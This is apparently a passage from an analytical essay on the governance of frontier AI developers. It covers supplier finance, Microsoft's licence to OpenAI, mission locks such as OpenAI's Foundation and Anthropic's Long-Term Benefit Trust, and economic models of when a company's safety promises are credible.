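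Amazon promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion tied to computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors wrote in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the money becomes available when Amazon delivers compute, until thirty months after the listing. If so, a late data centre could delay both the compute and the money, even if Amazon caused the delay.

Google and the chipmaker AMD paid part of what they had promised when Anthropic listed. The table shows what remained.

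| Supplier | Finance still available | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets and compute agreements |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Capacity milestones |
| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and use of its chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Rent falling due on leased chips |

Google and Amazon can withhold further money if Anthropic misses a target, but these conditions do not let them replace its directors. Google's remaining $10 billion is only about 4% of the cash Anthropic had after the listing, so the threat of withholding it is weak.

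It would strengthen if Anthropic's revenue fell sharply, because other finance would become harder to get at the same time. Broadcom disclosed in April that Anthropic's access to about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027 depended on Anthropic's continued commercial performance, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*.

Missing a revenue target also doesn't show whether a developer is losing customers or holding back a profitable model because it seems unsafe. In Aghion and Bolton's model, the investor takes over in bad times because the business then needs a different plan. If revenue has fallen because the board chose to be cautious, Google's condition could penalise the board for doing its job. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how long it could delay a model before missing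 a target.

### Broadcom's loans for chip rent

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent on the chips it leases to Anthropic. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. Notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. Over five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

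The loan lets Anthropic use the chips now and pay for them later. Broadcom gets a customer and knows Anthropic cannot spend the loan on salaries or a rival's products.

A default could make the notes less useful to Anthropic just when it needs them most. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay them. Anthropic has already put some cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit.

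After a serious default, Broadcom could demand immediate payment or offer more time in return for changes at Anthropic, such as higher prices or a plan to raise revenue. This is closer to Aghion and Bolton's model than Google's revenue targets are. Anthropic has enough cash to make such a default unlikely for now.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. In return for its investments, Microsoft received a licence to use OpenAI's technology, a share of OpenAI's revenue, and the exclusive right to host the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

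A licence improves a supplier's outside option. In the earlier three-party example, the research team and the compute owner could make only 80 out of 100 without the company because they had to rebuild its code. If a licence let them use the existing code and make 95, the company's share would fall from 10 to 5, and the team and the compute owner would gain 2.5 each. Microsoft's licence similarly made its 2023 job offer to OpenAI's staff more attractive.

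A supplier's licence can also affect a developer's other deals. According to press reports, OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through partly because Microsoft's licence would have extended to Windsurf's technology, and Microsoft sold a competing coding tool. Microsoft could hinder the purchase without a veto by declining to give up its rights.

Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's new technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI has described as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so too early (Fortune (2025)).

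The two companies have since rewritten most of these terms. The table draws on the announcements by Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026).

| Term | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choice of cloud for its own work | Microsoft only, then Microsoft first from January 2025 | Free, but OpenAI ordered another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services | Free, with Microsoft as the main provider |
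| Clouds that can host the API | Azure only | Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers | Any, though new products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until AGI | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI alone | An independent expert panel must confirm it | No effect on payments to Microsoft |
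| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Share of revenue | Share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | Same share through 2030, up to a fixed total |

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. It separately kept its rights to the model weights and the code that runs them, so that it could operate the models.

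The AGI clause made the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI depend on something nobody can measure. At first, the party that could declare AGI had great power over the other. The two then agreed to let experts check the declaration, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear what definition the experts would use. Six months later, the companies tied the payments to a calendar date instead. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone.

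### What Microsoft could and could not stop

Microsoft had a strong bargaining position in October 2025. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise its for-profit arm, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had warned that a $40 billion funding round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish reorganising by the end of the year.

Microsoft consented and ended up with a stake of about 27%, a longer licence and the $250 billion order, but it gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute orders. Both companies made concessions, and nobody knows what they would have agreed without the deadline, so the final terms don't show how much Microsoft gained from its veto.

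The next dispute is better evidence. In February 2026 Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI and become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing AI agents. According to Foley, Microsoft hinted that it might challenge the deal but did not sue. In April Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. Amazon later completed the investment and held roughly 5% of OpenAI (Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, 2026).

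Microsoft did not control who else could sell OpenAI's products, even though it was OpenAI's largest supplier and a major shareholder. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and reaching AGI will no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Particle.news reported that those payments are 20% of OpenAI's revenue up to a total of $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue.

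Exclusive resale is valuable to a supplier because it deals directly with the customers and can promote its own model to them or make a rival's easier to buy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their clouds, so Anthropic has avoided relying on one reseller. But in 2026 Anthropic still described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner, so it is less independent of Amazon than one would expect from the number of resellers.

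### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

A developer has much less room to bargain if its supplier also owns it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders did not think a single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build, and they spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure that nonprofit groups normally use. Google ended the talks that year, and DeepMind remained a subsidiary.

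Google owned DeepMind's code and computers and could refuse any change to its legal structure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also paid most of DeepMind's bills. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt, and nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies. DeepMind could not take the code to another cloud company without Google's permission, whereas OpenAI could ask Oracle or Amazon for compute when it wanted to depend less on Microsoft.

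DeepMind's researchers could still have resigned, and many would have been very hard to replace. They never publicly threatened to leave together over the talks, so the case does not show whether such a threat would have worked. It also doesn't show how much Google's control of compute mattered, because ownership alone let Google refuse.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gave him more real authority over Google's AI, but Google kept the formal authority that DeepMind had asked it to give up.

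### What competition authorities found

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers and sometimes part of their revenue. The cloud companies had also received various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to limit the developers' dealings with others. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services.

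The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The study did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

British merger law distinguishes between material influence over a company's policy and control of that policy. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but did not control it. The authority had opened its inquiry shortly after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, partly because Microsoft might have played an important role in his return.

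In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Google's influence over Anthropic fell short of "material influence", the lowest level of control that the merger rules cover. Two months earlier it had closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic without deciding how much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the rules to apply.

These findings support the view that a large supplier can have influence without control. They are a weaker guide to Anthropic today because they predate Google's and Amazon's 2026 investments, Broadcom's notes and most of the compute contracts.

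### How much the suppliers depend on the developers

Suppliers tied to a developer can also come to depend on it. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. The Chinese business article *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) estimated that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in undelivered cloud orders, according to Foley.

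Anthropic's suppliers are exposed too. trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026) reported that Anthropic would provide about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion borrowed by the company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying rent on the chips, Broadcom could lose a major customer and a lot of money. Fortune (2026) estimated that Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $135 billion in June. That is more than the minimum Anthropic must spend on Google's cloud through 2033.

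Any of these suppliers would lose a lot of money by ruining its customer, but the customer is the more dependent of the two. Microsoft would still have nearly nine-tenths of its revenue without OpenAI, while OpenAI would struggle to replace Microsoft's machines quickly. The largest suppliers have also diversified. Amazon and Microsoft each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both are developing their own models.

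Mutual dependence protects a developer's supply of compute more than it protects a safety decision. A supplier that needs a developer's payments has good reason to keep providing compute, but also to oppose a long delay to a profitable model. Zinner noted that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has pressured Anthropic. If one did, the board's best protection would probably be enough cash to keep paying its suppliers during a delay.

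## Legal devices meant to fix a developer's purpose

Even a board with enough cash to survive a long delay will delay only if it wants to. Directors leave, and their successors may care more about revenue. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore adopted mission locks, legal devices meant to keep a company to a stated purpose even when its owners or managers would prefer to drop it. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints all the directors of the commercial company. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, and the founders and staff hold special shares with votes of their own.

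### Why a founder might want to be bound

It is hard for outsiders to check whether an organisation keeps a promise to put a public purpose before profit. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, argued in 1980 that nonprofits exist largely because of this problem. Someone who pays an organisation to feed people in a distant country will probably never see whether the food arrives. If the organisation were a business, its owners could keep the money. A nonprofit's managers can draw reasonable salaries, but the law forbids them to share out its surplus, so they gain less by cheating the donor.

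The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer showed in 2001 that even a selfish founder may choose nonprofit status. In their model, people who run a nonprofit can enjoy its surplus only through perks such as shorter hours or a nicer office, which they value less than cash.

Suppose customers would pay 120 for a careful service and 60 for a careless one, but cannot tell which they are getting. Careful work costs 50 and careless work costs 30. The founder dislikes cheating her customers as much as she would dislike losing 12. In an ordinary business, cheating would save her 20, which outweighs her dislike of it, so nobody believes her promise of care. The best she can do is sell a careless service openly and keep 30. In a nonprofit, a surplus is worth only half as much to her, so the 20 saved by cheating would be worth 10, too little to overcome her dislike of it. Customers therefore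 believe her and pay 120. The surplus of 70 is worth 35 to her, more than the 30 she could make as an owner.

The promise stops being believable when the founder can gain more by cheating. If carelessness saved 30 instead of 20, she would gain 15 from it even in a nonprofit, and she would cheat. An AI developer might gain billions by releasing a model early, so a ban on dividends protects weakly. A nonprofit also cannot sell shares. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, but in 2019 it created a for-profit arm because donations would not pay for the compute it wanted.

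A company with shareholders can also lose its purpose through what Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called "amoral drift" in 2017. Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100 each, and a bidder who would drop its safeguards offers $110. Most shareholders would give up the extra $10 to keep the safeguards if the decision were theirs alone. But someone who owns one share in a billion will almost certainly not decide the outcome. If she refuses to sell and the bid succeeds anyway, she misses the higher price without saving the safeguards. She and the others therefore sell, and the bidder gets the company even though most of its owners would have preferred to keep the safeguards.

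Hart and Zingales wanted shareholders to vote on a bidder's plan for the company, because a shareholder who votes against it and loses has given up nothing. A mission lock addresses the same danger, that a bidder will buy the company and abandon its purpose, by giving control to someone who cannot sell it for a profit.

### OpenAI since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to stop it. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

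When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the commercial company became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms the Foundation's power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

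OpenAI made further commitments to both attorneys general. On safety questions, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance, and it promised to stay in California.

The Foundation received about 26% of the commercial company's shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Stokel-Walker still put the Foundation's stake at 26% in November 2026, although later share sales have probably reduced it. Amazon's purchase of roughly 5% would by itself cut a 26% stake to just under 25%, if Amazon bought new shares and the Foundation bought none. The Foundation's power over the board comes from a separate class of shares, so it does not shrink when the stake does.

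A more serious weakness is that most of the people who hold this power would be using it on themselves. When OpenAI restructured, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the commercial company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The undertakings called for the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did, but that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

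If the Foundation neglects its purpose, the attorneys general can sue. American law gives donors and the public much less power to sue. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued but lost in 2026, and the restructuring stayed in place.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Only two of Anthropic's five classes of shares carry a claim on its profits. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and Class N shares, which mainly belong to suppliers, normally have none. The other three classes give the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the founders and the staff particular votes.

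The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. It has five trustee seats, one of which was empty at the time of the listing. In late October the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) noted that the trustees own no shares in the company.

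Zinner reported that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. Zinner also reported that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, described this arrangement to Stokel-Walker as a gamble on the character of five people, and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

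The trustees' powers beyond choosing directors are less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If so, they could stop a decision only through the directors they elect.

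Anthropic must at least tell the trust about some decisions beforehand. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a right to advance notice of actions that could materially affect the business. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a forum writer, found that under the September 2026 charter this right covers handing over a sufficiently capable model or transferring a majority of the shares. Trustees who learn of a sale early can ask their directors to vote against it.

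The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

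The founders have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, and the Class F share lets them do this without losing control. However, it does not bind them to the mission. If four founders came to care mainly about profit, they could use the share to elect directors who agreed with them.

Anthropic's other employees hold Class E shares, which matter most for one of the trust's four board seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat and let the staff decide by a vote. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the director in that seat without alleging misconduct. Rijo found that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares.

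### How the arrangements can end

The founders may give up the Class F share ten years after the listing, and it disappears if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days. The board then splits into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. This slows a takeover. With seven directors, a shareholder who won every election could replace at most three in the first year and would need a second year to get a majority. A takeover would be harder still while the trust lasts, because the trust would keep electing most of the board.

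The trust has no expiry date. In 2024, critics mainly complained that shareholders might be able to overrule it under an agreement Anthropic had not published. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The charter at the time, quoted in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, let shareholders change the trust's rights with 85% of the votes. Another route required large majorities of several groups, including the founders. Anthropic has since answered the complaint about secrecy by filing the trust agreement with its listing documents.

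Shareholders still need 85% to end the trust, and 凤凰网 mentions another way to end it, in which the trust steps down with the board's approval. The listing has made the shareholder vote much harder to win, because many small investors never vote. The founders might also be able to block it. They hold about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.7 billion together. Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, and at least a third of them are non-voting Class N shares, so the founders own roughly 15% of the Class A shares. They will lose this position if they give away most of their shares without keeping the votes. Rijo found that two charities have already given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the right to vote their shares.

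| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust elects four, one of them subject to a possible staff vote; the founders control the vote for three |
| Who removes directors | The Foundation | The trust can remove its own four, with the same limit on one; the founders control the vote on the rest |
| Who can change the arrangement | The Foundation, after notice to the attorneys general | The trust and the board together, or 85% of ordinary shareholders |
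| Who can sue over the purpose | Two attorneys general, and large shareholders | Shareholders, including most staff who own shares |

Delaware law lets shareholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. In a listed company, owning $2 million of shares is enough to sue. The average Anthropic employee has share awards worth over $40 million, which means many employees could sue once they own the shares outright. They would probably lose, because courts accept a balancing decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have approved it.

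### If the founders and the trust disagree

Anthropic's trust can be sure of only three of the board's seven seats if the founders oppose it, although most accounts give it a majority of four to three. The nominating committee can send the trust's fourth seat to a staff vote, and KSL reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. In a quarrel between the founders and the trust, each side would therefore start with three seats, and the staff might decide who got the remaining one.

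The directors do not have to vote with whoever elected them. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, holds one of the trust's seats but may agree with the founders about a particular model. The trust could then replace him. This would be slower than winning his vote, and it would need the staff's approval only if he holds the protected seat.

An empty trust seat on Anthropic's board helps the founders. In late October the trust had only three directors on the board because it had not replaced one who resigned in May. Under the September charter, loops noted, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept that rule when it listed, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have settled a tied vote on whether to release a model, though probably not one on his own dismissal.

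The founders can't remove the trust by themselves either. Under Delaware law, the board must propose most changes to a company's charter before shareholders vote on them. The founders' 50.1% lets them approve a proposal, but the directors elected by the trust can stop it from reaching a vote as long as they hold a majority of the board.

### Which rights survive a walkout

The theory of ownership suggests testing each of these rights by asking whether its holder could use it if most of the staff or a large supplier objected.

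A right to refuse a takeover works without anyone else having to act. A bidder who bought 80% of Anthropic's Class A shares would still have only about 40% of the general votes, and would fall short of the 85% needed to end the trust and its control of four board seats. The company can also refuse to sell its model weights without anyone else's cooperation, because it owns them.

A rival that wants a developer's staff more than the company itself can make them offers directly, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's staff in 2023. A 2025 Harvard Law Review note applied the idea of amoral drift to OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that key staff and suppliers, as well as shareholders, can push a company towards profit. Keeping votes from investors does not reduce the pressure from staff and suppliers. At Anthropic, the staff's shares were worth about $235 billion at the offering price, so a decision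 that halved the share price would cost them more than $100 billion.

A right to halt a release is easy to use, but the halt itself may be hard to maintain. OpenAI's safety committee can order one, and no employee can lawfully release the model without the company's permission. During the halt, the company must go without the revenue and keep frustrated researchers from leaving. A halt of a few weeks would probably survive almost any objection, but one lasting a year might not, especially if a rival released a similar model in the meantime.

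The right to replace the chief executive is the weakest of these devices, because a new chief executive can do little if the staff will not work for her. OpenAI's directors used this right to remove Sam Altman in 2023, but reversed their decision within five days. The OpenAI Foundation has the same right today over a much larger company, and nothing in the restructuring makes the staff more likely to accept its choice.

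Suppliers cannot vote down any of these decisions, because their shares carry no right to choose directors. They have the most influence over long halts, since a developer with falling revenue needs their patience.

The attorneys general pass the test best, because their power does not depend on anyone at OpenAI agreeing to work. But their position was much stronger before the deal closed in October 2025, because OpenAI needed their consent to meet SoftBank's deadline. This was a form of hold-up that favored the public. To enforce the undertakings now, they would have to go to court, which might take years. State officials also cannot easily judge whether a particular model is safe, and may not hear of a problem until the model is in use.

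Trustees also get most of their information from the company, so they may not know when to use their rights. Advance notice helps, but a trustee who receives a long technical document has formal authority with little real authority. Giving the trust its own technical staff, whom Anthropic could not dismiss, would help more than giving it another vote.

### Are mission locks too weak or too strong?

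Some critics think the people who guard a company's mission have too much power. Fortune (2026) described a paper by Weiss arguing that such guardians hurt both investors and the mission. Weiss's main example is OpenAI. Directors removed Sam Altman because they did not trust him, but he is still at the company, while they and many of the researchers who worried most about safety have left. Weiss also thinks OpenAI's directors are hardly more constrained today than in 2023, so they could do similar damage again.

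Other critics think the guardians have too little power, as the 2024 forum post about Anthropic's trust argued. Both complaints can be true, because a board that can dismiss a popular leader but cannot keep the staff can wreck a company without being able to direct it. Its legal power is therefore dangerous to investors and of limited use to the public.

Weiss's claim that the guardians made OpenAI less safe is harder to accept. Nobody knows what would have happened if the board had not fired Altman, and some of the researchers might have left anyway. The crisis may also have led the attorneys general and the press to watch OpenAI more closely, which would have helped them preserve the nonprofit's control in 2025.

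Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law professor at Harvard, doubted after the 2023 crisis that unusual governance could restrain AI companies by itself. Taking power from investors removes one reason to chase profit, but it doesn't give the new holders a strong reason to serve the public. Anthropic's trustees, for example, have no shares that would tempt them to put profit first, but they also lose no money if they neglect their duties, and only their fellow trustees can decline to reappoint them. Their reputations are probably their strongest incentive to do the job well.

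A case from outside AI supports the critics. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling in the territories. The independent board sued, a judge refused to block the sale while the case was pending, and the two sides settled. Unilever controlled the business, so it could sell part of it even though the board had a say over the mission.

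Defenders of these locks can reply that this case is an argument for a stronger lock, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, where the guardians choose the directors of the company that owns the assets. Their best arguments are about what a lock does before a crisis.

A legally fixed purpose affects who joins the company. A researcher who cares about safety has more reason to join a developer that is credibly committed to it, and may accept less money there. If the staff can overrule the board by threatening to leave, this effect could matter more than any vote, because it changes what the staff will want. But the effect may fade as a company grows rich. After Anthropic's listing, some of its employees were already complaining about colleagues who had come for the shares.

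A lock also discourages takeovers and pressure from investors. This may cost investors little. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with several classes of shares returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable stocks in the three years after listing. Those with a single class returned about 2 points less. The difference does not show that founder control raises returns, since founders of the most promising companies can more easily insist on keeping control.

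Finally, a stated purpose gives legal cover to people who want to be cautious. Craigslist's founders lacked that cover. They ran an ordinary corporation mainly as a service to its users, and tried to protect that policy from eBay, which owned 28% of the shares. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down their main defences, ruling that directors of a for-profit corporation may not adopt such measures to defend a policy that openly rejects shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors avoid this problem because the company is a public benefit corporation, and an engineer who raised a concern with her manager could also cite the charter's purpose.

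This protection also has a drawback for anyone who distrusts the leaders. A comment under the 2024 post on Anthropic's trust suggested that the trust may exist more to free the leaders from shareholders than to constrain them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as making directors accountable when the company's decisions could affect far more people than its investors. The trust may well do both. It gives shareholders less power over Anthropic's leaders, but it has not yet overruled those leaders in a public dispute.

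### A staff vote written into the charter

凤凰网 described Anthropic's staff vote as writing into the company's rules the kind of power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023. The vote resembles Rajan and Zingales's recommendation to give legal rights to whoever already has practical power, so that people waste less effort on fighting.

A vote has some clear advantages over a walkout. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could reject the board's decision only by threatening the company's survival, and the directors had to guess how many of them were serious. Anthropic's employees could vote against a director and keep working. If the trust won the vote, its director would also start with evidence that most of the staff accepted the decision.

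The rule about competitors makes the vote harder to capture. Without it, a rival could gain some influence over Anthropic's board by hiring a few hundred of its researchers. The rule also means employees who want to oppose the trust must vote before leaving for another developer.

The vote gives the staff limited power. According to 凤凰网, the nominating committee decides whether to hold a vote, so employees who dislike a director cannot demand one. If the trust and the committee agree, the staff have no say. The company's leaders can therefore use the vote to appeal to the staff against the trust, but the trust cannot do the same against them. Employees who know and like their managers will probably side with them against four trustees they have hardly met.

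The result would also be a poor measure of how many people would resign. An employee risks almost nothing by voting but could lose millions of dollars in unvested shares by resigning. If 60% of the staff voted against a director, perhaps only a small fraction would leave over it. The trust might then lose the vote even though it could have withstood a threat by staff to resign.

On balance, the staff vote reflects the limits of formal control more than it fixes them. The trust could not easily impose a deciding director on a hostile workforce, and a vote is a less disruptive way to find out whether the workforce is hostile. It cannot stop employees who lose the vote from leaving, because the charter does not and could not take away their right to resign. It also covers only one seat on the board. If four directors voted to hold back a model that most employees wanted to release, the charter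 would give the staff no vote on the matter, but they could still threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

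## What would make a safety commitment binding

Whoever wins a dispute inside a frontier AI developer also decides whether it keeps its promises to the public. Most of those promises are in the company's safety framework, a published policy on the tests and safeguards required before it trains or releases a model. Because the company writes this policy and can change it, the policy is binding only if breaking it would harm the company more than following it would, or if an outsider can force the company to comply.

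### Why careful work is hard to put in a contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) provides the model behind the example of private prisons that save money on guards. A contractor runs a facility for the government and can spend time looking for ways to cut costs. Each cut also lowers quality, but the contract is too vague to rule it out.

Suppose that spending e on the search saves 20√e but does e worth of harm to the public. The savings minus both the spending and the harm are 20√e − 2e, which is highest at e = 25. The contractor doesn't bear the harm, so it maximizes 20√e − e and spends 100.

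| | Spent on finding cuts | Costs saved | Harm to the public | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for everyone | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Best for the contractor | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

In the second row the contractor is 100 better off and the public is 100 worse off.

An AI developer that promises to test a model thoroughly before release can test for one week instead of four, hire less experienced testers, or stop looking for problems once the results seem good enough. Each of these saves time without clearly breaking the promise.

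In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own framework, and two of the lapses it found differ in how easily outsiders could detect them. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which anyone with the dates could verify. It also admitted that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which makes a model look safer than it is. Someone who saw only the scores would probably have missed that omission.

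Hart and colleagues assumed that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the saving, though they noted that the opposite case is easy to analyze. That case is the worrying one for AI. If a skipped test would have revealed that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the harm could be thousands of times the saving.

In the model, when cost cuts do a lot of harm, it is better for the government to run the service itself, because a public manager needs permission for each cut. But that manager, like the mine manager after the power plant's purchase, has less reason to look for good ideas. Replacing the contract with a law doesn't solve the problem either. Hart and colleagues treated regulation as another incomplete contract, and a law requiring "adequate" testing is as vague as a company's promise of it.

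### When a company keeps a promise that no court enforces

Companies keep many informal promises because they want future business, the same concern that restrains suppliers. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) works out when this concern is strong enough to make companies keep such promises.

Let G be the gain from breaking the promise, V the yearly value of being trusted, and δ the weight the company gives to next year compared with this one. The later years are together worth V(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), so the company keeps its promise if

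G ≤ V × δ/(1 − δ).

Baker and colleagues wrote the same condition with an interest rate, r, where 1/r equals δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose a developer would gain 30 by breaking a promise, and being trusted is worth 5 a year. Let δ be the value the developer places today on a gain of 1 next year. If δ is 0.9, future trust is worth nine times 5, or 45, and the developer keeps its promise. If δ is 0.8, future trust is worth only four times 5, or 20, and the developer breaks it. The developer switches from breaking the promise to keeping it when δ rises above about 0.86.

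A race between developers can easily push δ across that line, because the weight a company puts on next year depends partly on whether it expects its present position to last. If a developer starts with a δ of 0.9 and then comes to believe that a rival has a one-in-nine chance each year of pulling ahead for good, its effective δ falls to 0.8. Its leaders then have less to lose by breaking the promise, even if they are as honest as before.

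V measures the value trust adds over the company's next best option. Baker and colleagues showed that a good enough alternative can make a valuable promise impossible to sustain. If most customers would keep buying from a developer they no longer trusted, V might be 3 instead of 5. Even at a δ of 0.9, the future would then be worth only 27, and the promise would fail.

Secrecy also weakens a promise. If outsiders have a 50% chance of ever discovering the breach, the expected loss falls from 45 to 22.5, which is again less than 30.

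### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Half a dozen people told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's leaders gave the team a much smaller amount in the ordinary quarterly budget and routinely refused its requests for more. Both team leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, less than a year after announcing it. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

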